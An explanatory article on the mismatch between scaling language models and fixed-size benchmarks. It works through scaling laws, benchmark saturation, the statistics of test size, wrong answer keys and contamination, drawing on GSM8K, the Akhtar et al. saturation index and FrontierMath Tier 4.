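# Growing AI Capability and Fixed Test Sets: Can Evaluation Keep Pace?

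## What is the mismatch between growing models and fixed tests?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to improve when developers give them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), more training text and more computing power. The tests that researchers use to measure these models do not grow in the same way. Each test has a fixed number of questions and a highest possible score. Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025) named this problem the evaluation generalization issue in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, a survey of how researchers test language models. Their argument combines a fact about how tests work with a fact about how training works, drawn from rather different literatures.

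### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a published set of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A grader, which may be a person, a short program or another language model, checks each answer against an answer key. In the simplest case, a model's score is the percentage of items it answers correctly.

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is one of the simplest benchmarks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 word problems, each of which takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer in the key is 72. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems,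 other contractors solved them without seeing the key, and a problem was included only if the two answers agreed. About 7,500 of the problems are for training, and the rest form the test set, which has 1,318 problems according to *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025).

The grader for GSM8K checks only the final number. This makes grading easy and consistent, but it ignores the reasoning. A model can get the right answer through bad reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues found this in some of their models' solutions. A score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the settings used to generate text, and even the software and hardware. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that such choices can shift scores by up to 70%. A benchmark therefore has to fix its procedure as well as its questions, and scores from different laboratories may not be comparable even when the questions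 are the same.

### What a scaling law is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. They measure its error by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the loss to the model's number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

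*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces work on scaling laws back to 1993. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) was, as far as its authors knew, the first study to measure scaling trends across a broad range of applications. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a power law in parameters, data and computing power, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, although they noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

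Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and fitted the form that most later work uses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Computing power does not appear separately because it is roughly proportional to N times D.

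The constants in the original paper were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed values less accurate. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the formula gives penalties of about 0.08 each for limited parameters and limited data, so the predicted loss is 1.97. Multiplying both the parameters and the data by ten, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, lowers the loss to 1.89. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) then rises from about 14% to about 15%, and the limit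 set by E is about 16%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same general point that, because the exponents are small, very large multiples of computing power can produce only modest reductions in loss.

Small reductions in loss mattered partly because they went together with large gains on tasks that people wanted done. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to correct this advice, recommending that model size and training text increase in equal proportion. They tested the new advice with Chinchilla, which used the same computing power as Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla outscored Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that spans 57 school and professional subjects.

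The other reason is that a developer who knows the curve can estimate what a larger model will gain before paying for it. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, summarize the field's conclusion that models keep improving with scale in an idealized limit where no resource runs short. They also warn that these scaling laws are not like the laws of physics. The exponents can change with how developers prepare the data or set up the training, and the form of the equation may partly reflect how researchers fit it.

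### A contradiction between training and testing

Cao and colleagues start from the scaling laws, writing that performance can improve "seemingly without bound" as parameters, computing power and data increase, although the formula does have a limit. Test sets can't keep growing in the same way. A person has to write each good item and others have to check it, which takes money and time, and every added item makes the test more work to run. An evaluation that kept adding items for as long as models kept improving would become impractical, so the field measures growing models with tests of fixed size.

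They call this a fundamental contradiction between how developers train models and how researchers test them. "Contradiction" is a little loose, since they describe a gap between two rates of growth, not a logical impossibility. The gap can make a test fail in two ways. A model may outgrow the test, so that its score no longer distinguishes it from other strong models. Or a model may have abilities that no item in the test requires, so the score never measures them. The second failure can occur even when scores are low.

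Cao and colleagues formally state the evaluation generalization issue as "how to leverage a bounded evaluation pipeline to assess an unbounded model capacity". They want an evaluation method that supports conclusions about abilities outside the test, including abilities that a model has not yet shown or that only its successors will have. This requires more than harder questions, which researchers have been writing all along. The survey's timeline of mathematics benchmarks starts with primary school problems in 2017 and reaches Olympiad problems and beyond in 2024.

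### GSM8K from 74% to 95%

The survey's example of models outgrowing a test is GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 74% to 95% within two years. Cao and colleagues do not name the models behind the two figures, and they use the rise mainly to argue that people can no longer write new benchmarks by hand fast enough. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their own results and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%, some 57,000 times as many as their largest model had. They called the extrapolation naive, and better methods reached that score long before models grew that large. In the same paper, training a second model to pick the best of many candidate solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

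The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score a model can get in practice. Wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions can push it below 100%, because a model that answers such an item correctly gets no credit. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained errors serious enough to break them. If the true figure was close to 2%, the ceiling was about 98%, and the best models, at 95%, had about 3 points left to gain rather than 5.

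Whether 3 points is a lot depends on the resolution of the benchmark, the smallest difference between two models that it can detect above chance variation. Any set of items is a sample, and a model that scores 95% on these questions might have scored 94% or 96% on others like them. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, the standard error, is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. With 1,318 items and a score of 95% the standard error is 0.6 points. For the difference between two models with separate errors of that size it is 0.85 points, and by the common 95% standard of confidence a difference has to be about twice as large as that, or 1.7 points, before it counts as real. At 74% the same calculation gives 3.3 points. The instrument had in fact become finer in absolute terms, but the space it had to work in had shrunk much faster. At 74% there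 were 24 points below the ceiling, about seven times the resolution, and at 95% there were 3 points, less than twice the resolution.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and by default judges saturation from the scores of the top five models, so a single score of 95% is not enough to establish it. The paper also uses a more cautious standard error, which replaces the sample size n with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not look immune to saturation. When the best models have similar scores far below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which can end when a new kind of model arrives. If a benchmark was a valid test of a task, saturation may simply mean that models can now do the task, which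 is a reasonable reading for grade-school arithmetic.

A benchmark's coverage is the share of the abilities of interest that its items sample. GSM8K requires nothing beyond early algebra, so a perfect score on it would not show whether a model can prove a theorem, and it would be even weaker evidence about whether the model can summarize a contract. A broader benchmark covers more abilities, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) observes that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people use a general model for. The paper adds that developers usually report a collection of benchmarks for this reason, but that this is only a partial remedy.

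The last term is contamination, the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the public web, which often includes benchmark questions. A model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score will then be too high. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), which reviewed 283 benchmarks, lists these inflated scores as one of the field's three major problems.

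Cao and colleagues treat contamination as a consequence of the mismatch. They argue that a limited test samples only part of what a model can do, and its score is used to estimate the rest. When a model has memorized the sample, its measured abilities match the test's contents exactly, which gives it an advantage over other models that its wider abilities do not justify. The size of this advantage varies because different models will have seen different items, so comparisons between them become unfair. This seems to explain why a leak does so much damage, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why leaks happen, because a much larger test would leak just as easily if someone posted it online.

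### Four directions

The survey ends with four proposals for getting more out of a limited test, all of which it describes as early work. The first is to predict how a model will perform on a wide range of tasks before testing it, using results from smaller models or from the early stages of training. The second is to make the test data adaptive, so that the evaluator chooses further items based on the model's earlier answers and concentrates on the areas where it fails. The third is to add new metrics, such as Cao and colleagues' Model Utilization Index, which estimates how much of its internal machinery a model used to reach a given score, on the theory that a model that uses less for the same score is more capable. The fourth is to read a model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before its answer, for signs of strengths and flaws that a right-or-wrong mark doesn't show, although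 these traces often reflect only part of the computation that produced the answer.

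## Does the argument hold, and how large would a test have to be?

The argument of Cao and colleagues is easier to check as a list of steps:

1. Models improve without limit as developers add parameters, data and computing power.
2. A test that people can afford to write and run has a limited number of items and a highest possible score.
3. A limited test cannot measure an ability that grows without limit.
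4. Evaluation therefore falls further behind as models grow.

The survey argues that tests are limited and cites scaling laws as evidence of model growth. It assumes without argument that a limited test cannot measure an unlimited ability, and this assumption needs the most correction.

### Do models improve without limit?

The loss does not. A recent example comes from MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for any one token. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, reproduce the formula that Microsoft fitted to its smaller models:

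L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^−0.177

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Microsoft trained the model on 50 trillion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, using the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. The formula then gives a loss of about 0.80. Only about 0.11 of this lies above the floor of 0.70, which no amount of computing power would remove. These curves predict well. Bu and colleagues forecast the model's final loss to within 0.3% using Microsoft's formula, the training curves of the smaller models and three early checkpoints of MAI-Base-2. But the floor is an extrapolation. Lavie and colleagues' warning that the form of such equations may partly reflect the fitting applies to it.

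The gap between a model's loss and the floor can keep shrinking indefinitely. In Microsoft's formula, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the remaining gap. Whether this amounts to unlimited improvement depends on how loss translates into success on tasks, which a scaling law for loss does not specify.

Researchers usually bridge the two in the way that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes: they fit one curve from computing power to loss and another from loss to benchmark score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the middle step. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the results on twelve benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple formula fitted the scores:

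−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy as a fraction, adjusted on multiple-choice tests for what a model would score by guessing. A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. When accuracy is high, −ln Q is close to the error rate (0.051 compared with 0.05 at 95% accuracy), so the error rate falls roughly as a power law in compute. The formula includes no minimum error rate, because Krajewski and colleagues assume that a perfect model could answer every item correctly.

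This removes much of the difficulty with "without bound". A score cannot pass 100%, but the error rate can keep halving, so a capped score is compatible with unlimited growth in the ability behind it. Bu and colleagues use the same fact when they fit accuracy (Q) on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, through its log odds, ln(Q/(1 − Q)), which have no maximum. The log odds are 2.9 at an accuracy of 95%, 5.3 at 99.5% and 7.6 at 99.95%, so each tenfold cut in errors adds about the same amount.

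The evidence for this form is decent but limited. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of larger ones trained with up to 6.7 times the computing power. Its predictions missed by 2 points on average and by nearly 6 on GSM8K, while the two-step methods missed by more than 4 points on average. Even the larger models scored well below 100% on most of the benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about scores close to the ceiling. The law also describes the benchmark as much as the model, because overall accuracy combines the curves of many items and its shape depends on their mix of difficulties. *Item Response Scaling Laws* gives an example from repeated attempts. The chance of never succeeding on a single item should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, but improvement across a whole benchmark follows a slower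 power law because some items are extremely hard.

The best defense of Cao and colleagues is that their argument doesn't require capability to grow without limit. A fixed test stops working once models have passed its hardest items, so a long but finite rise in capability is enough to make it fail. In this weaker form, the claim about growth seems sound.

### The number of items and the highest score are separate limits

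Adding another thousand grade-school problems to GSM8K would make its scores more precise but would not raise the highest possible score. The survey's "mismatch" covers three failures with different remedies: a ceiling that leaves no room for higher scores, scores too imprecise to tell models apart, and poor coverage of the abilities that matter.

If every answer key is right, a long enough test can distinguish a model that scores 99.90% from one that scores 99.95%, so the cap at 100% is not a problem in itself. The difficulty is that errors are rare near the cap, and a difference between two low error rates is hard to distinguish from chance. With correct keys, the ceiling problem is therefore a shortage of test items, and we can calculate how many would be enough.

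Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool, so a model's score on the test estimates its score on the whole pool. The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. A score of 95% on 198 items is therefore uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

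The calculations that follow are illustrations. They assume independent items, one answer per item and, to begin with, correct keys. Suppose that one model gets a small share e of the items wrong and that its successor gets e/2 wrong. The variance per item is about e for the older model and e/2 for the newer one, which makes the standard error of the difference √(1.5e/n). The difference itself is e/2, and at 95% confidence it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors:

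e/2 = 1.96 × √(1.5e/n), which gives n ≈ 23/e

It takes about 2,300 items to detect that the error rate has halved from 1%, and about 23,000 to detect that it has halved from 0.1%. In both cases the older model makes about 23 mistakes and the newer one about 12. Items that both models answer correctly don't help distinguish them, so the test has to be long enough to collect that many mistakes. GSM8K, with roughly 1,300 test items, is just large enough to detect a halving from 1.7%.

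If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, the required number of test items grows as the same power. If ten times the compute halves the error rate, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3, the number of items has to double with every tenfold increase. That is a substantial increase, but it is slower than the growth in training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues advise increasing model size and data equally, so ten times the compute trains a model about 3.2 times larger. Each answer then takes about 3.2 times as much compute to generate, if its length stays the same. Running twice as many items therefore takes about 6.3 times as much compute, while training takes ten times as much. Cao and colleagues give efficiency as the reason that tests cannot keep growing. On these numbers, there could be enough compute to run the larger tests, and the difficulty is finding people to write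 and check the items.

### Sixty-four items of the right difficulty

The requirement of 23/e items comes from testing strong models on easy items. A test with harder items can be much smaller. When the error rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, the odds of a correct answer roughly double, from 99 to 1 to 199 to 1. Suppose the same improvement doubles the odds on a harder set of items, which models pass about half the time. The score on that set then rises from about 41% to 59%, a gain of about 17 points, compared with half a point on the easy items. The log odds rise by ln 2, or 0.69, and near a score of 50% the standard error of the difference in log odds is √(8/n). The rise equals 1.96 standard errors when n is about 64.

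A test of 64 items is enough to detect a doubling of the odds that a model passes an item, at any level of ability, provided that models at that level pass about half the items. If models fail only 1% of the items, the test needs 36 times as many to detect the same improvement, and if they fail 0.1%, it needs 360 times as many.

A limited test can therefore cover a very wide range if its items differ enough in difficulty. A ladder of twenty sets of 64 items, with the odds of success halving from each set to the next, would span about a millionfold change in those odds. It would contain 1,280 items, slightly fewer than the GSM8K test set, and each model would need to take only the sets near its level. Suppose ten times the computing power doubles the odds. After a millionfold increase in computing power, a test made only of easy items would need 64 times as many items, while the ladder would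 need only six more sets, or 384 items.

The claim that a limited test cannot measure a growing ability is too strong. A fixed set of items of similar difficulty does become too easy as models improve. If models answer half the items correctly, their score reaches 95% after the odds of a correct answer double a little more than four times. The rise in GSM8K scores from 74% to 95% took a little under three doublings. But keeping up requires only a modest number of items if somebody can supply harder ones. The main difficulty is getting enough hard items, which are expensive to write and check.

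This calculation assumes that an improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard items. The simplest form of item response theory, a statistical model that places test takers and items on one scale, makes the same assumption. But an AI model could easily become more reliable at arithmetic without getting any better at proofs. Sixty-four items are also enough only because doubling the odds is a large improvement. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 3 points around a score of 50% requires about 2,100 items.

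Items can also be too hard. The calculation is symmetrical, so detecting a rise in the pass rate from 1% to 2% takes over a thousand items. If a model fails all 64 items in a set, the 95% upper limit on its true pass rate is still 4.6%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, raises this point about benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), which often have fewer than 1,000 items and in one prominent case fewer than 100. Such small tests might be defended on the grounds that nobody can guess the answers, and Wang accepts that solving one important open problem would be convincing on its own. But a set of such problems gives no information while every model fails all of them, and once some models pass some of them, the ordinary statistics apply.

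### Statistical power, paired comparisons and repeated answers

Tests of the sizes calculated so far would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real difference, a probability known as statistical power. They are just large enough for the true difference to equal 1.96 standard errors, so the observed difference will fall below that threshold about half the time. Raising the power to the usual 80% means replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formulas. Because the number of items depends on the square of this value, the test has to be about twice as large, with about 130 items instead of 64, or about 4,700 instead of 2,300.

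*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many standard test sets in language research were too small to detect the effects that papers claimed. In a worked example, Miller calculated that researchers would need 969 items to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power. He recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

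Researchers can reduce the number of items needed by using a paired comparison, which measures the difference between two models item by item. My figures treated the models as if they had taken separate tests, but they usually answer the same items. If the same items are hard for both models, much of the chance variation cancels out. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that for many benchmarks the paired variance is about s(1 − s), half of what separate tests would give. Pairing therefore halves the number of items needed, which roughly offsets the increase required for extra power.

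It does less to slow the growth in test size. In the most favorable case, the newer model fails only items that the older one also failed. With one answer per item, the required test size then drops from 23/e to about 8/e, which still doubles whenever the error rate halves.

Averaging several answers to each item can help more. Language models often give different answers to the same question, and Wang separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of items. Prediction noise was usually larger, and averaging reduces it. In his example, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models scoring near 50% is 11 points with separate tests and single answers. It falls to 8 points with either pairing or averaging, and to between 2 and 4 points with both.

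How well averaging repeated answers works near the ceiling depends on which errors remain. If a model's 1% of errors are random slips spread evenly over the items, ten answers to each of 230 items will contain as many slips as one answer to each of 2,300. If the model always fails the same few items, asking again adds nothing. Averaging also gives a model more tries than a person would normally get on an exam, but this changes only the precision of the score, not its expected value.

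A test can also be less informative than its number of questions suggests. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the simple estimate, so the benchmark is about as informative as 1,000 independent items. On MGSM, which translates 250 grade-school problems into several languages, the ratio was 1.9, so its 2,500 items are about as informative as 700 independent ones.

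The method of testing can add errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the missing uncertainty came from the choice of items, correcting for it would take about three to six times as many items. But some of it may come from the wording of prompts or from an AI judge, in which case adding items would only measure the same distortion more precisely.

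### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys put a ceiling on scores, and adding items doesn't remove it. If a share w of the keys is wrong, a model that is always right scores 1 − w. A model with a true error rate of e has a measured error rate of about w + (1 − w)e, assuming the grader marks every answer to an item with a wrong key as wrong. With w at 2%, a model that errs on 1% of items appears to err on 3.0%, and a model that errs on 0.1% appears to err on 2.1%. A tenfold drop in the true error rate therefore lowers the measured rate by less than a third.

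Cobbe and colleagues put the share of wrong answer keys in GSM8K at no more than 2%, which would be about 26 problems in its test set. A model that scores 95% has 66 answers marked wrong, so up to two-fifths of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the answer key. Progress would also appear to level off at 98% even if models kept improving. Krajewski and colleagues propose a version of their law with a ceiling below 100% for this reason.

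The table shows roughly how many items a comparison needs at 95% confidence when the error rate halves, or, in the top row, when the odds of success double. It assumes separate tests and single answers.

| Error rate before and after | Correct keys | Correct keys, 80% power | 2% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% to 41% | 64 | 130 | 66 |
| 10% to 5% | 210 | 430 | 270 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 2,300 | 4,700 | 8,500 |
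| 0.1% to 0.05% | 23,000 | 47,000 | 650,000 |

Wrong keys hardly affect the hard items, because 2% is small next to the 50% or so that models get wrong anyway. Hard items are more likely to have wrong keys, since fewer people can check them, but even if one key in ten were wrong, the required test would grow only from 64 items to about 78. On easy items, wrong keys soon outnumber the models' real mistakes, and the required test grows with the square of 1/e.

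A paired comparison avoids most of this problem. When both models correctly answer an item whose key is wrong, the grader marks both wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Wrong keys therefore interfere less with ranking two models than the last column suggests. They are still a serious obstacle to measuring how often either model fails, which anyone planning to rely on that model needs to know.

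The obvious remedy is to correct the answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary word problems on the cleaned versions, so part of what looked like noise in the old tests was real unreliability. Not every item needs checking, because most of the bad keys should be among the items that the best models get marked wrong. For a model that scores 95% on GSM8K, that means 66 items. Checking only these items would miss a wrong key if the models had memorized it or made the same mistake. A score above the known ceiling would be a sign of contamination, because a model can exceed the ceiling only by matching wrong keys.

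### What harder items leave out

Adding more items, or harder items of the same kind, does not make a test cover more abilities. Miller's standard error describes how a score would vary across other items from the same pool, and it does not measure abilities outside that pool.

Krajewski and colleagues, for example, trained one family of models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and another on C4, which contains only web text. In the C4 family, accuracy on general questions rose along the same kind of curve as before, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. An evaluator who used only the general benchmarks would have seen steady progress in both families and missed the largest difference between them.

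In practice the problem may be milder. Wang found that models with similar overall scores also tend to succeed and fail on the same items, and he suspects this is because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. As long as that holds, a small sample of items is quite informative about the rest of a benchmark. The C4 models show that this depends on what developers put into the training data.

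In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2024) raise a deeper objection, that a metric is only a stand-in for how good a system is for the people who use it. If a program suggests words as someone types, for example, its developer could measure the time saved, the number of edits or the number of suggestions accepted, and each measure could favor a different program. What counts as good also depends on the user, since a suggestion that suits a casual message may be wrong for a scientific paper.

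Diaz and Madaio then link this to scale, because larger datasets and larger populations of users contain more distinct groups. A system may serve some of these groups better than others by a common standard, but the groups may also want different standards. Diaz and Madaio cite research showing that measures of algorithmic fairness developed in the West miss divisions that matter in India, such as caste, and other research in which people from different demographic groups disagreed about which messages were toxic. As the number of groups grows, so does the risk that a single metric conflicts with what some of them value. Diaz and Madaio therefore ask "progress for whom?", since a curve that rises on that metric may hide a decline for some people.

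Diaz and Madaio make an argument about what could go wrong, with supporting examples, but they do not measure a scaling law by a particular group's own standard and show that it fails. Their closest evidence is that some metrics got worse with model size, as in a 2021 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans on which larger models gave less truthful answers. They also describe performance as improving "superlinearly" with data, whereas the scaling laws for loss show diminishing returns, but their conclusion does not depend on this. Their point applies slightly differently to a fixed benchmark. New groups start using the models while the test stays the same, so the people whose standards shaped the test become a smaller share of those it is supposed to represent.

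One reply is to report results separately for each group. *Representation Matters* (2021) fitted scaling laws in which each group had its own exponents, with one term for the number of training examples from that group and another for the total number. On one image dataset, nearly all of a group's improvement came from its own examples, and almost none from the total. So researchers can at least ask which groups a model is improving for, although the study's estimates were unstable. This method requires a list of the groups and a metric that all the groups accept, and Diaz and Madaio doubt that either is available.

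The objection is also much weaker where people agree on what a correct answer is. Everyone agrees that the answer to the problem about Natalia's clips is 72, and people can likewise agree on whether a proof is valid or a program passes a set of tests. The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as advice, summaries and moderation, which is a large part of what people use these models for.

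If the groups are known, the number of extra items is manageable. Suppose that each of fifty groups needs its own set of items, matched to the models' level, to detect a doubling of the odds. Fifty comparisons at 95% confidence would produce two or three false alarms by chance, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold. This raises the requirement from 64 items per group to about 180, or about 9,000 in total. But the members of each group would first have to agree on what a good answer is, and if two groups want opposite things from the same answer, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

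## How quickly do benchmarks stop separating the best models?

GSM8K became too easy within a few years, but one benchmark is weak evidence about the rest. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks and found that the best models were hard to tell apart on 29 of them. To choose the benchmarks, they read 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five. They added tests from highly cited papers and tests that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known defects, and the scores of the five best models on a public leaderboard.

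### The saturation index

The study's index starts from the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best. Dividing this gap by the standard error of the difference gives R, and the index is

S = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between the scores grows relative to chance variation, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation and at least 0.9 very high. These cutoffs are strict, since an index of 0.7 means that the gap is only 0.6 standard errors, far below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

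On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The study's cautious standard error, based on the square root of the test size, is 3.4 points. R is therefore 0.30 and the index is 0.92, which is very high.

The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. It does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the study uses the highest score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose developers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues regard this as a sign of stagnation, but LiveBench still counts as one of the 29.

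A plateau below 100% can also come from faults in the test. The paper cites OpenAI's explanation of why it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Many of the tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

### Age, secrecy and authorship

Of the 29 saturated benchmarks, 14 were in the very high category. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The paper's abstract says that saturation increases with age, but its results section reports that this trend was not statistically significant. The difference between the two age groups is 11.6 points, with a standard error of at least 13 points however the 60 benchmarks are divided between them.

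How the benchmarks were chosen may hide a stronger trend. Developers tend to drop tests that no longer separate their models, so an old benchmark that still appeared in five recent reports had probably lasted better than most benchmarks of its age. Young benchmarks are more informative about speed, and more than two-fifths of them had tightly clustered top scores within two years of release.

In slides for their 2026 conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues list private test sets under "myth busting", as a safeguard that does not prevent saturation. The evidence is much weaker than that label suggests, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study found no evidence that secrecy helps, but with so few private benchmarks it was unlikely to find any even if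 secrecy does help.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, probably because experts write harder questions. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the best models after years of use. But harder questions do not prevent saturation permanently. The paper prints full records for two expert-written tests, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and both were saturated. The top five scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.80.

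Two other common safeguards made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, and the paper attributes the difference to age. This explanation is a little strained because age was only weakly related to the index in the same data, with an average of 0.51 for the youngest group of benchmarks and 0.60 for the oldest.

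Larger tests had lower saturation, and the paper treats test size and age as the two most consistent predictors. The result for size follows partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. A test of 50,000 items with the same top scores as MATH-500 would have an index of 0.42, compared with 0.92 for MATH-500. Larger tests do separate models better, as sampling theory predicts, but the study is not independent evidence of this.

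### How much the count depends on the formula

The square root in the study's standard error formula makes the standard error 4.7 times larger for a test of 500 items and 5.6 times larger for a test of 1,000, both ordinary sizes. Some increase is reasonable, because leaderboards combine scores from different testing setups. But even Messing's estimate that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small would justify multiplying them by 2.5 at most.

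The table shows the results for the paper's five worked examples when the formula uses the full number of items. LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many subjects.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with full test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
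| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

The study's own sensitivity test also shows that the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the choice of standard error. With the full test size, only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. When the formula ignored test size, 23% did, and when it used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. Akhtar and colleagues reply that most benchmarks moved only to a neighboring category and that their order hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The order does seem reliable,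 but three of the five examples in the table move by two or three categories. A less cautious standard error would probably give a count much lower than 29.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: fourteen months

Measuring how long a benchmark takes to saturate requires a dated record, such as the one for FrontierMath, rather than a survey of benchmarks at one moment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024, after older mathematics tests had largely stopped separating the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its 300 original problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several years.

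In July 2025, Epoch AI added 50 still harder problems, called Tier 4. The problem writers were mostly professors and postdocs, who each did a few weeks of research and condensed the result into a question whose answer a program could check. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). On September 12, 2026, the outlet reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated.

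| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
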